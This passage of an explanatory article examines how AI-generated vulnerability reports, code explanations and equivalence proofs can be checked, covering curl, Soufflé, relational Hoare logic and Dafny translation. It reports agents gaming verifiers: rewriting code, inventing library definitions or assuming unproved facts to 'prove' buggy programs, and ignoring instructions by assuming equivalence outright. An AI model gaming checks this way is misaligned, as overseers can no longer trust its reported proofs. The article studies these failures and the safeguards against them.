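The extra context was often a single fact. For `storebuffer`, the fact was that the buffer has enough space. Another report claimed that one thread could free a cookie while another was still using it, and the added fact was that only one thread runs that code. Several Python functions failed only when the caller passed a value of the wrong type, so Liu and colleagues added the expected type.

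These results fit the explanation that missing information caused the false witnesses. However, Liu and colleagues added the context by hand and chose it to match answers they already knew, whereas a user investigating a new report wouldn't know which fact was missing. They also report results with added context only for false claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding context would also suppress witnesses for real vulnerabilities.

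Nothing independent of the language model checks whether a completion is admissible, either. The compiler confirms that the program builds, and AddressSanitizer confirms that the overflow happens, but the language model decides whether the surrounding code is plausible. Liu and colleagues call this self-validation, because the model that made a claim should be able to build a program that supports it. In most of the tests, though, the claims came from other sources. The original prompts for the curl reports were never published, so Liu and colleagues reconstructed them. The results show what GPT-5.4 accepts as plausible, which may differ from what the original model assumed.

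### When no witness turns up

WitGen found no witness for seven of the 50 published vulnerabilities, so an empty result doesn't show that code is safe. Curl provides another example. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl and had 29 reports by the next day. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that six of the findings received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Fort's account comes from AISLE, which sells the system, but Stenberg's post was public before AISLE announced its findings.

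A witness can refute a safety claim but not prove one. To prove that `strcpy` is safe in the WebSocket code, a developer can write the two assumptions about the encoder as its postcondition. A verifier then proves that the copy is safe with any encoder that meets the postcondition, and separately proves that curl's encoder meets it. Liu and colleagues point out that such specifications are completion models that someone has written down. Kishor and colleagues' tool divided its proof about `ProcessReq` similarly.

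### Reproducing the failure in the real program

A developer who has the whole program can try to trigger the bug there rather than in invented surrounding code. Success would be stronger evidence than WitGen's, because all the code involved is real. It also takes more work, since the input must pass through the rest of the program to reach the suspect line. To reproduce the alleged overflow in `storebuffer`, for example, a reporter would have to find an input that makes curl call the function with too little space.

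AI-written reports now often include such a reproduction. Curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because it received so many worthless submissions, and its policy is now never to pay for reports. After the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to around 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024 (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October invented reports had practically disappeared and many reports came with good reproducers. He told the Swedish magazine at etn.se (*New problem*) that better tools were the main reason and that countless other projects had seen the same change.

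A reproduction counts as evidence only if someone runs it. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine an older report that included a debugger session and the processor's register contents after a crash. All of it was made up, including the function that supposedly crashed. The Linux kernel's revised rules, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, require a reproducer with every security report and expect people who use AI to test it first. If the reproducer fails, or the AI tool can't produce one, the rules advise seriously doubting the report. This divides the work reasonably between reporters and maintainers, although a real bug can be hard to reproduce.

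Working reproducers have not ended the disagreements. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the developers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The scanner had found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases, but the developers considered only five to be vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its threshold for the lowest severity level, which explains some of the gap.

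Most of these disagreements are about how people use curl, so reading more source code cannot settle them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that AI models find odd combinations of options that curl does mishandle but that people are unlikely to use. Some of these failures happen every time, so a developer who tried the combination would notice at once.

Assessing these reports takes people's time. In one week of October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. Since 26 October, the project has asked reporters to submit low- and medium-severity problems publicly, partly so that more people can help judge them. The Linux kernel project also handles fixes for AI-found bugs publicly, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

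A project can tell reporters in advance which uses it considers admissible. The curl vulnerability disclosure policy excludes small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can cause, and attacks that depend on tricking someone into running a harmful command. It also excludes most problems that arise only when an application uses the library in undocumented ways. The policy is in effect a written completion model for curl's surroundings. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, publishes a similar document that classes the operating system and the developer's own code as trusted, but not data from the network.

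AI scanners can use these documents too. Nesbitt, in *Not a Security Issue*, describes running two of them on curl in May 2026. One found a function that calls itself without a depth limit, wrote a 150,000-line configuration file to exploit it, and caused a stack overflow, which AddressSanitizer confirmed. The scanner had also read curl's policy, and it filed the finding as an ordinary bug because an attacker would have to control the user's configuration or command line.

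In an informal comparison, Nesbitt saw fewer irrelevant findings than in similar runs on projects without a written policy. A scanner that misapplied the policy could dismiss a real vulnerability, as a model that filters warnings can. In this case the scanner's summary listed the finding and the reason for excluding it, so a maintainer could overrule the exclusion.

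## Checking the steps of a model's argument

A claim that code is right for every input, or that two programs always behave alike, needs an argument, because no witness can prove it. When a language model supplies the argument, the verdict can be right even if some of the steps are wrong.

This Python function counts the whole numbers covered by a list of ranges:

```python
def count_covered(ranges):
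    covered = set()
    for low, high in ranges:
        covered.update(range(low, high + 1))
    return len(covered)
```

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked Llama 3.2 to predict the output of a function that counts the integers covered by a list of ranges. For [1, 3] and [5, 8], the correct output is 7, because the ranges cover 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The model answered 8. When told that this was incorrect, it answered 7, but explained that the first range includes 1 and 2 and the second includes 5, 6, 7 and 8, which is only six numbers. A developer who relied on this explanation would expect [1, 3] alone to give 2 instead of 3.

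Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked nine models to predict the outputs of 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and to explain each prediction. Experts labelled every explanation of a correct prediction without knowing which model had written it. They counted the reasoning as sound if it correctly described how the program gets from its input to its output.

| Model | Year | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
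|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 2024 | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 2023 | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 2024 | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| GraniteCode (8B) | 2024 | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| SemCoder (7B) | 2024 | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 2024 | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 2025 | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 2025 | 100% | 0.2% |

The paper's main finding is that models trained for code reach 10% to 50% of their correct predictions through flawed reasoning, but that range comes from small models from 2023 and 2024. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Reliable Code*, a page about the project, the original study covered six models of up to 8 billion parameters. The revised paper added newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, for which the 0.2% is one program each. LiveCodeBench dates from 2024, so the three models from 2025 may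 have seen its programs in training.

The labels may also count flawed reasoning as sound. The Llama explanation above is one of the paper's examples of *sound* reasoning after feedback. In another such example, GraniteCode had to decide whether "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". After being told that True was wrong, it switched to False, the only other possible answer, and explained that the first letters of the two words are "an", when they are "aa".

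Orvalho and Kwiatkowska argue that even the strongest models are fragile, because rewriting a program without changing its behaviour cut their scores sharply. GPT-5.2's score fell from 97.1% to 29.0% when the last iterations of a loop were moved outside it. But all nine models, strong and weak, kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores. The same pattern would appear if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be rewritten this way and the others counted as failures, so the drop is weak evidence about reasoning.

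Predicting a single run of a program is also easier than arguing about all possible runs. Models from late 2026 still make false statements in arguments about all possible runs, as an example below shows.

### Turning an explanation into facts

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, worked with an agent that searches a code base, answers a question about it and explains the answer. One question concerned a C++ loop that runs while this condition holds:

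```cpp
str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

The agent often answered that reading `str[i]` was safe because the check `i < len` kept `i` inside the string. But C++ evaluates the left side of the condition first, so the program reads `str[i]` before checking `i < len`. If `i` starts beyond the end of the string, the read is out of bounds. In other runs, the same agent identified this problem.

A second language model could review the explanation, but it might make the same mistake. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) analyses 1,069 mismatches from existing evaluators of reasoning about code and proposes a better evaluator, VERA, which gathers evidence before it scores an explanation but still relies on a language model for its judgement. The templates used in semi-formal reasoning make a missing step easier to see, but they do not check the steps.

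Sistla and colleagues instead have a model translate the explanation into Datalog, a language of facts and rules. Soufflé, a Datalog engine, then derives everything that follows from them. Two conditions must hold for the explanation to be correct:

1. The code implies the claims. Every fact taken from the explanation is true of the program.
2. The claims imply the conclusion. The facts, together with the rules, are enough to establish the answer.

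**Soufflé checks only the second condition.** Sistla and colleagues state this openly and leave the first to future work.

They illustrate the method with a five-line program that should pass only zeros to the function `output`. The model's claims about the program become five facts, one for each line:

| Line | Code | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int a = 0;` | `defZero("a", 1)` |
| 2 | `int d = 2;` | `defNonZero("d", 2)` |
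| 3 | `output(d);` | `outputFn("d", 3)` |
| 4 | `int c = a;` | `copy("c", "a", 4)` |
| 5 | `output(c);` | `outputFn("c", 5)` |

The second fact means that d receives a non-zero value on line 2, and the fourth means that c receives a copy of a on line 4. Under the rules the researchers supply, a copy of a variable is zero if the original is zero and non-zero otherwise, and the program is unsafe if it passes a variable to `output` after giving it a non-zero value on an earlier line.

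From these, Soufflé derives that c is zero, so line 5 is harmless. It also derives that d became non-zero on line 2 and went to `output` on line 3, so it correctly classifies the program as unsafe.

Now suppose the model misreads line 2, or forgets to mention it.

| Fact about d | True of the code? | Soufflé's result |
|---|---|---|
| `defNonZero("d", 2)` | Yes | Unsafe |
| `defZero("d", 2)` | No | No danger found |
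| None | Left out | No danger found |

In the second row, Soufflé's deduction is correct. The five facts describe a safe program, but not the one in the file, which Soufflé never reads. In the third row, the result is wrong because the example assumes the program is safe if Soufflé doesn't derive a danger.

### Explanations of real bugs

The first experiment used 20 bugs from Google's internal projects. In each, a tool called MemorySanitizer had caught a running program using a value that nothing had set. The bug was therefore certain, and the agent only had to explain its cause. Soufflé accepted an explanation if the extracted facts contained a complete chain:

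uninitialized(x, l₁) ∧ flow(x, l₁, y, l₂) ∧ use(y, l₂)

In words, x has no proper value at location l₁, whatever x holds there reaches y at location l₂, and the program uses y there. Here, if a fact is missing, the result is "don't know" rather than a false assurance.

The agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and explained each of the 20 bugs five times. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. Soufflé verified 18 of the 88 after one extraction, and most of the failures occurred because the model left out facts that were in the explanation. Repeating the extraction five times and merging the results raised the number verified to 36, or 41%. The paper's abstract instead reports the number of bugs with at least one verified explanation, which was 13 of the 20. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the extraction, 27 of the 88 passed after one attempt.

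Sistla and colleagues say that their verifier has "perfect precision" because any explanation it accepts "is indeed verified". This is true by definition if "verified" means that the facts imply the conclusion. If it means that the explanation is correct, Soufflé can't guarantee it, because it would not detect a false fact.

The experiment gives some support for the stronger meaning. Soufflé accepted none of the 12 explanations that people had judged invalid. But this result is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 22% if the 12 explanations are independent. Several may concern the same bug, in which case the rate could be higher.

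Merging five extractions adds a risk, because a `flow` fact invented in any one round could complete the chain for a wrong explanation. Sistla and colleagues argue that merging is sound for practical purposes, since each round only adds missing facts and the formal check will catch any inconsistency. But the condition above contains no negation, so an extra fact can turn a "don't know" into a yes but never a yes into a "don't know". Merging also hides disagreements between the extractions that comparing them could reveal.

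The gap is more serious the more often the model's facts are false. A small experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) checked such facts against the programs. The model deepseek-chat predicted the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, and the researchers extracted 1,257 claims from its reasoning. All 337 claims about the programs' control and data flow were true. The errors were in claims about values specific to one run, such as the length of a string or the number of passes through a loop. These claims were wrong 3.0% of the time on one set of programs and 0.4% on the other, and several of the errors occurred in arguments that still reached the right answer. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts errors in this kind of task into nine categories.

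This result suggests that a model can reliably state the structure of a short, self-contained program. It is weaker evidence that a model can do the same for Google's code, where a value may pass through several files and libraries, and where Sistla and colleagues saw the agent make unjustified assumptions about functions it hadn't read.

A tool can check some claims against the code if a verifier supports the language. LORIS, by Li and colleagues, looks for errors in a model's argument about a loop invariant. It first takes the conditions that the argument gives as true before the loop, adds them to the C program as assertions, and checks them with Frama-C. This catches arguments that assume a range for a variable that has no defined value. LORIS then tests each later step assuming the earlier conclusions are true, even if one of them failed, so that it marks only the step where the mistake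 occurred as wrong.

### Judgements that two programs are equivalent

In the second experiment, Sistla and colleagues asked whether small changes to a program altered its behaviour. They chose 20 pairs of program versions by hand, mostly from code review questions and changes that make C code safer. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the question and gathered the relevant code. In a separate call, the model wrote facts about both versions, and Soufflé derived from these facts whether the versions were equivalent.

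In one pair, the original ran a block of code if `session_input.has_value()` was true, and the new version ran it if `IsEmpty(session_input)` was false. The agent declared the two equivalent because functions with these names are usually opposites, and it did so even when the researchers included the definitions. `has_value()` checks whether a value is present, while `IsEmpty` checks whether a message has zero length, and a message can be present but have zero length. Soufflé treats functions with different names as different unless the facts show otherwise, so it reported that the versions were not equivalent.

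Another pair of programs differed in the order of the two halves of the loop condition shown earlier. Putting `i < len` first removes the bug, because the program then checks the length before it reads the string. The agent again labeled the versions equivalent. Soufflé's result again contradicted that label, because the facts listed different conditions controlling the read in each version.

The agent gave eight wrong answers in total, and Soufflé caught six of them. The full results, rearranged here, show how it did so.

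| Correct answer | Agent's answer | Soufflé's answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Different | 6 |
| Different | Equivalent | Different | 6 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Different | 3 |
| Equivalent | Different | Different | 2 |

Soufflé returned "different" for 17 of the 20 pairs. A checker that always returned "different" would have caught the same six mistakes and been right on 12 pairs. Soufflé was right on 15, so the evidence that the analysis can recognise equivalent programs comes from three pairs. In one of the pairs it wrongly rejected, the only change was replacing a `switch` statement with a chain of `if` statements.

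A cautious checker can still be useful. Soufflé accepts two versions as equivalent only when their facts match, so a developer can concentrate on the pairs it rejects. But an acceptance is only as reliable as the facts, and the model that wrote them also misjudged eight pairs.

### A proof about two programs at once

Extracting facts from an explanation fails when the explanation is vague or the extraction is incomplete. Wang, Miltner and Chen avoid this in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026) by having the model write its argument in a form that a program can check.

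The main example draws one row of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each pixel, the program sets x and y to 0 and then updates them repeatedly. An optimised version does fewer multiplications and also resets x and y at a different moment. The simplified versions below keep only the reset, and `update` stands for all the work on one pixel.

The original resets x and y at the end of a pixel, if another pixel follows:

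```python
x, y, px = 0, 0, 0
while px < width:            # point H
    x, y = update(x, y, px)
    px = px + 1
    if px < width:
        x, y = 0, 0
```

The rewritten version resets them at the start of every pixel except the first:

```python
x, y, px, first = 0, 0, 0, 1
while px < width:            # point H
    if first == 0:
        x, y = 0, 0
    x, y = update(x, y, px)
    px = px + 1
    first = 0
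```

Both versions process every pixel from the same starting values and finish with the same x and y. Wang, Miltner and Chen asked GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 three times each whether the full programs were equivalent, and all six answers were correct.

The arguments were less reliable than the verdicts. In the answer the paper examines, Opus stated that x and y are equal in both programs whenever the outer loop reaches H. In a run with two pixels, the first pixel ends with x = 5 and y = 0. At the next visit to H, the original has reset both to 0 but the rewritten version still holds 5 and 0, so the statement is false even though the verdict is true. GPT-6.1-Sol made no such false statement, but its argument by induction over the pixels omitted the relation between the two programs at H that the induction requires.

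To state such relations exactly, Wang, Miltner and Chen use *relational Hoare logic*, which extends preconditions and postconditions to a pair of programs. A judgement in this logic has the form

C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′

Here C is a fragment of the first program and D a fragment of the second. Φ relates the variables of the two programs before the fragments run, and Φ′ relates them afterwards. The judgement is valid if, from any starting values that satisfy Φ, either both fragments run forever or both finish with values that satisfy Φ′. The marks ⟨1⟩ and ⟨2⟩ show which program a variable belongs to.

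For example, suppose the first program adds 1 to x and the second adds 2 to y. If y⟨2⟩ = 2x⟨1⟩ holds beforehand, it also holds afterwards, because y + 2 = 2(x + 1). The relation holds exactly even though the two values differ unless both are 0.

The Mandelbrot proof needs a relation that is true at every visit to H, in other words a loop invariant for two programs at once. Call it I. It requires px to be the same in both programs and one of three cases to apply:

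- *Before the first pixel*, `first` is 1, and x and y are 0 in both programs.
- *Between pixels*, `first` is 0, px is below `width`, and x and y are 0 in the original. They can have any values in the rewritten version.
- *After the last pixel*, `first` is 0, px is no longer below `width`, and x and y agree.

Opus's statement about H left out the middle case. With I in place, the proof can split one pass through the loops into three judgements. In all three, px is the same in both programs.

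| Fragment of the original | Fragment of the rewritten version | Relation before | Relation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reset x and y unless this is the first pixel | I, and px < width | x and y are 0 in both |
| Update x and y, advance px | Update x and y, advance px | x and y are 0 in both | x and y agree |
| Reset x and y if another pixel follows | Set `first` to 0 | x and y agree | I |

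The first row pairs a reset in one program with no code in the other, so the proof can line up programs that do the same work at different times.

*Composition* joins these judgements into a proof about the whole pass. The checker confirms that the relation after each row implies the relation before the next one. The last row ends with I, so I holds again at H and the argument covers any number of pixels. When the loops end, px is no longer below `width`. Either there were no pixels, and x and y are still 0 in both programs, or the third case applies. The final values agree in both cases.

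If Opus's original statement replaces I, the third row fails. Between pixels, the original code resets x and y to 0 while the rewritten code keeps them at 5 and 0, so the two versions disagree at H. The checker would report the failure at that step.

When asked for a formal proof instead of an explanation, Opus found the three-case invariant itself and eventually produced a valid 87-step derivation. The proof replaced, rather than confirmed, Opus's earlier argument, which contained a false step.

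### What the model may leave to the solver

A model may be unable to prove every judgement, so the format allows it to leave some as explicit *assumptions*. The SMT solver cvc5 then tries to validate these assumptions and the implications that connect the steps. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules and cvc5 validates all the assumptions and implications.

In its first attempt at the Mandelbrot pair, Opus proved only that the two programs start in matching states. It assumed the judgement about the outer loops, which contain 80.33% of the programs' statements. When asked to derive that judgement, it supplied the invariant but assumed the judgements about the inner loop bodies. It derived those in a further round. GPT-6.1-Sol derived everything in its first attempt.

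Wang, Miltner and Chen use *derivational coverage* to mean the share of an argument that a model derives rather than assumes. GPT-6.1-Sol and the smaller GPT-6-Luna both ended with accepted proofs for the same 146 tasks. Assumptions covered 6.61% of the statements in GPT-6.1-Sol's proofs and 76.62% in GPT-6-Luna's. GPT-6.1-Sol produced 93 proofs without assumptions, and GPT-6-Luna produced two.

The difference affects the strength of the result as well as who deserves credit for it. When cvc5 checks an assumption that contains a loop, it unrolls the loop between 10 and 80 times and uses 16-bit integers. If it can't decide, it tries again with inputs between −7 and 7. Like CBMC, it can miss a difference that appears only after the last unrolled pass. A derivation that uses an invariant covers any number of passes, but cvc5 still checks its implications, by default with 16-bit integers. "Accepted"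 can therefore mean anything from a nearly complete proof to a bounded search for counterexamples.

At the extreme, a model can assume that the programs are equivalent and derive nothing. The researchers instructed models not to use assumptions as a shortcut, but 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 accepted first attempts did this, as did 50 of Qwen3.8-27B's 80. Such proofs are likely to pass because the benchmark includes only pairs whose equivalence cvc5 had already validated.

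Inserting extra computations made some pairs harder. As a result of this flaw, GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate oddly rose with difficulty, from 28.6% with no insertions to 50.0% with two. Of its 29 accepted proofs for pairs with two insertions, 20 derived nothing.

### How five models performed

The benchmark has 100 pairs of programs, each written in two invented languages, for a total of 200 tasks. The first language replaces familiar symbols, so that □ means addition. The second also reverses every condition, so that a loop repeats while its condition is false. These changes make it harder for a model to rely on patterns it learned from Python or C.

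The table combines both languages. The last two columns describe the models' first attempts, without feedback.

| Model | Right verdict in ordinary English | Proof accepted | Statements covered by assumptions in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94.0% | 16.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.0% | 40.0% | 94.1% |

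In each language, every model reached the right verdict on at least 66% of the tasks, while the share of accepted proofs ranged from 36% to 94%. GPT-6-Luna had the lowest figure on both measures, in the language with reversed conditions. The gap between verdicts and proofs is clearest for Qwen3.8-27B, which was nearly always right about equivalence and correctly predicted the results of single runs for more than 90% of the pairs, but produced the fewest accepted proofs and derived very little in them.

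A checker can reject a proof even when the reasoning is sound. Of the 436 first attempts that the checker rejected, 170 were in a format it couldn't read. Opus had this problem in 58 of its 200 attempts, so its 54.5% score partly measures how well it followed a demanding format.

Among the other failures, GLM-5.3's most common mistake was to assume something false. In one proof, the first program multiplied `counter` by `factor` and the second multiplied it by 2. GLM's invariant left out the fact that `factor` was 2, so the proof didn't rule out a `factor` of −1. With that value and `counter` at −3, the two programs would compute 3 and −6.

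GPT-6-Luna had more trouble connecting its claims. In 161 of its first attempts, cvc5 validated every assumption, but 23 of these still contained a false connecting implication. Usually one fragment established a relation that was too weak for the next. Opus made a similar mistake when its invariant allowed `step` to be 3 at a branch that required it to be 2. A reviewer who checked every claim separately would miss an error like this.

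With feedback, the overall acceptance rate rose from 56.4% to 80%. Opus improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%, while GLM-5.3 reached 79.5% and GPT-6-Luna 73.5%. The feedback identified failed steps and false implications, but the models also had chances to correct their format, derive their assumptions, and revise the whole proof up to twice. The researchers then counted the best version. No comparison group received the extra attempts without the diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the diagnoses contributed.

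Feedback also didn't make every model derive more of its statements instead of assuming them. The share of statements covered by assumptions fell from 77.4% to 23.2% in GLM-5.3's accepted proofs, but it was still 76.4% in GPT-6-Luna's and 74.6% in Qwen3.8-27B's.

### Can a model check its own claims?

Wang, Miltner and Chen also tested whether the solver was necessary. They took the assumptions and connecting implications from the models' proofs and, in a separate call, asked the model that wrote each proof whether each one was true. Judging these claims is much easier than writing a proof, because the model receives one precise claim and the rules of the language.

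The models agreed with cvc5 98.82% of the time, but most of the claims were true, and a checker matters most when a claim is false. Of 411 claims that cvc5 refuted, the models accepted 27 (6.6%), so a model used as the only checker would accept about one false claim in 15. That is good enough to help a model find mistakes in a draft, but not to verify a proof, because a single false claim can lead to a false conclusion.

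### What the proofs cover

All the pairs in the benchmark are equivalent. A model that always answered "equivalent" would score 100% on the verdicts, so these scores don't show whether a model can recognise a harmful change. In Sistla and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 20 pairs were different, and the agent called six of those equivalent. The proof checker should reject a false proof of equivalence unless the difference is beyond cvc5's limits, but the benchmark doesn't test this because none of its pairs differ.

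The programs are also small, with 25 to 86 statements in total per pair, and the languages have only whole numbers, assignments, conditions and loops. The languages' simplicity makes the first of Sistla and colleagues' conditions checkable. The researchers defined exactly what every statement does and gave the models 36 proof rules that match those definitions. A similar system for C++ would need rules for memory, exceptions and library calls before it could express the question about `has_value` and `IsEmpty`.

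## Translating a whole program for a verifier

Few everyday programming languages have a verifier that covers the whole language, because someone must first define exactly what every feature does. A language model can get around this by translating a Python program into Dafny or C, which have mature verifiers. But if the model accidentally removes a bug in translation, the verifier may produce a valid proof about the translated program while the Python program still has the bug.

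*PyVeritas* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses a language model to translate Python into C, then checks the C with CBMC. Qwen2.5-Coder, the best of four downloadable models, produced C that CBMC verified and reviewers judged equivalent to the Python for 83.7% of one set of programs and 92.0% of another. The figures for Llama 3.2 were 43.0% and 28.0%. The tool runs both versions on the same assertions and discards C code that fails where the Python passes. The rule as described doesn't cover cases where the Python fails but the C passes because the model fixed a bug while translating. The model also receives a description of what the program should do, which could lead it to make such a fix.

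Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, describes a method from Microsoft Research designed to reduce this risk.

### Five stages and three unchecked artifacts

The method starts from a program, a property described in ordinary English, and the documentation of any libraries the program uses. It then has five stages:

1. *Intent formalisation.* The model turns the documentation into formal descriptions of the library functions and a precondition. It also writes the desired property as an assertion in the original language.
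2. *Program translation.* The model translates the program into the verifier's language.
3. *Specification translation.* The model does the same for the assertion.
4. *Proof search.* The model proposes invariants and lemmas, which are smaller statements that help to prove the main one. The verifier checks them.
5. *Proof mapping.* The model explains the finished proof in terms of the original program.

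The verifier's guarantee covers only stage 4. The user must trust what the earlier stages produce: the translated program, the translated specification and the formal environment (the library descriptions and the precondition). Lahiri acknowledges this and aims for high measured accuracy instead of end-to-end soundness. The version in the experiments takes its assertions from an existing dataset and leaves out stage 5.

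### A proof about an average

Lahiri's main example is a short Python function, shown here with the list renamed `xs`:

```python
def shifted_mean(xs):
    "Average the list after adding 1 to each element; xs must be non-empty."
    return sum(x + 1 for x in xs) / len(xs)

assert shifted_mean(xs) == sum(xs) / len(xs) + 1
```

The example assumes that the list contains exact fractions. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the assertion fail. For the list [10¹⁶, −10¹⁶], adding 1 changes neither number after rounding, so the function returns 0 while the assertion requires 1.

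The Dafny version, without the proofs of its two lemmas, is:

```dafny
function Sum(xs: seq<real>): real {
  if |xs| == 0 then 0.0 else xs[0] + Sum(xs[1..])
}

function Shift(xs: seq<real>): seq<real> {
  seq(|xs|, i requires 0 <= i < |xs| => xs[i] + 1.0)
}

method ShiftedMean(xs: seq<real>) returns (r: real)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures r == Sum(xs) / (|xs| as real) + 1.0
{
  r := Sum(Shift(xs)) / (|xs| as real);
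  ShiftedSum(xs);
  DivDistrib(Sum(xs), |xs| as real);
}
```

Here `|xs|` is the length of the list and `xs[1..]` is everything after the first element. `Sum` is the model's description of Python's built-in `sum`, and the `requires` line comes from the words "must be non-empty". These two form the environment. `Shift` and the line that computes `r` are the translated program, and the `ensures` line is the specification.

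The last two lines call the lemmas. Writing n for the length of the list, the first lemma is

Sum(Shift(xs)) = Sum(xs) + n

Dafny proves this by induction. Both sides are 0 for an empty list, and each further element x adds x + 1 to both sides. The second lemma is that (a + n)/n = a/n + 1 for any n other than 0. Putting them together gives

r = (Sum(xs) + n)/n = Sum(xs)/n + 1

which is the postcondition. The precondition ensures that n isn't 0.

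### What an unrestricted agent proves

Now suppose the developer had written this line instead:

```python
return (sum(xs) + 1) / len(xs)
```

This adds 1 to the total once instead of once per element, so the result is right only for a list with one element. A verifier shouldn't be able to prove the assertion, but an agent that controls the translation can still get a proof.

Lahiri tested this by asking an agent to write a Dafny method that included the specification and passed the verifier. The agent could revise its work in any way after each failure. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs in the dataset and 98% of the buggy ones. Lahiri assigned each false proof one main cause. The table's last column shows how each cause might look for the buggy average.

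| How the agent got its proof | Share of false proofs | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrote the code | 57% | Add 1 to every element after all |
| It restated the goal with library functions it had made up | 35% | Define a new "mean" that contains the same bug |
| It assumed something without proving it | 8% | Assume that 1/n equals 1 |

56% of the false proofs also contained an unjustified precondition. Here, requiring the list to have exactly one element would be enough for a false proof to succeed, because the buggy line is correct in that case. Dafny can't detect that any of these changes is a mistake, because it never receives the Python program or the developer's intention.

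### Fixing the problem before the proof starts

Lahiri's main safeguard is *goal-blind staging*. The model writes the library descriptions and the precondition before it is given the specification, so it can't tailor them to make the proof easier. While it translates the function body, the only errors it receives concern syntax, types and undefined names. These help it produce a well-formed program but don't show whether a proof would succeed.

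In *TrustedCode* (2026), a model translates Python into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verifier, and then receives the error messages together with its whole translation. If those messages include failed proofs, the model could get rid of them by changing the program's meaning.

Lahiri's model must also label every line of the translation. A `src:` label quotes the Python line that the translated line came from, and a `synth:` label marks a line with no counterpart in the source, such as a loop invariant. The tool rejects any unlabelled line. The labels make invented code easier to find, but they don't establish that a Dafny line means the same as the Python quoted above it.

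Proof search can't change the translated program, the library descriptions, the precondition or the goal. The tool rechecks this after every round of repairs, so the model can only add lemmas, invariants and other proof steps. The tool also checks that the precondition doesn't contradict itself and that the translation introduces no unproved assumptions.

Systems in which a model writes new code protect the specification in similar ways. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a tool that regenerates the formal specification before the final check and requires every proof obligation to appear word for word in the model's solution. *AxDafny* (2026) checks whether the agent modified the specification or used an empty proof. Lahiri has to protect the program as well, because it already exists and the translation must preserve its bugs.

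### Proving that a program is wrong

Dafny will fail to prove the assertion for the buggy average, but it can also fail on correct code. Lahiri therefore requires a separate proof that the program is wrong.

The model reads the Python code and suggests an input that might break the assertion, such as [0, 0]. The tool adds this input as a precondition and negates the postcondition. For [0, 0], the buggy function returns (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, while the specification requires 0/2 + 1 = 1. Dafny proves that the two values differ, and running the Python code on the same list makes the assertion fail.

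Adding a precondition is safe here because one failing input is enough to show a bug, as long as the original precondition allows that input. If the model suggested an empty list when the original precondition requires a non-empty one, the two conditions would contradict each other, and Dafny could then prove anything. To guard against this, the tool also has Dafny try to prove "false" under the same conditions, and it rejects the refutation if that proof succeeds.

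A second version of the method translates the Python into C and uses CBMC to search for a failing input. The model also writes C code for the library functions from their documentation. If CBMC finds no failure within its limit on loop passes, the tool abstains.

Lahiri requires the C translation to be free of overflow and other undefined behaviour, because an overflow in C may not correspond to anything in the Python program.

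In *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code*, Shivaji, Havelund and colleagues report that their system found all 23 planted bugs in a set of small Python programs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 18 when it read the same programs without tools. But three of the five "bugs" Claude missed were overflows in programs with no assertion to violate, and Claude had correctly concluded that Python's integers don't overflow. These three cases are useful to someone who plans to run the code in C, but they are poor evidence that translation finds more bugs in Python.

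Shivaji and colleagues call their method bug hunting and don't present it as proof that the Python is correct. They recommend running the original program on any failing input, which would expose a counterexample that exists only in the translation.

### The test on 206 programs

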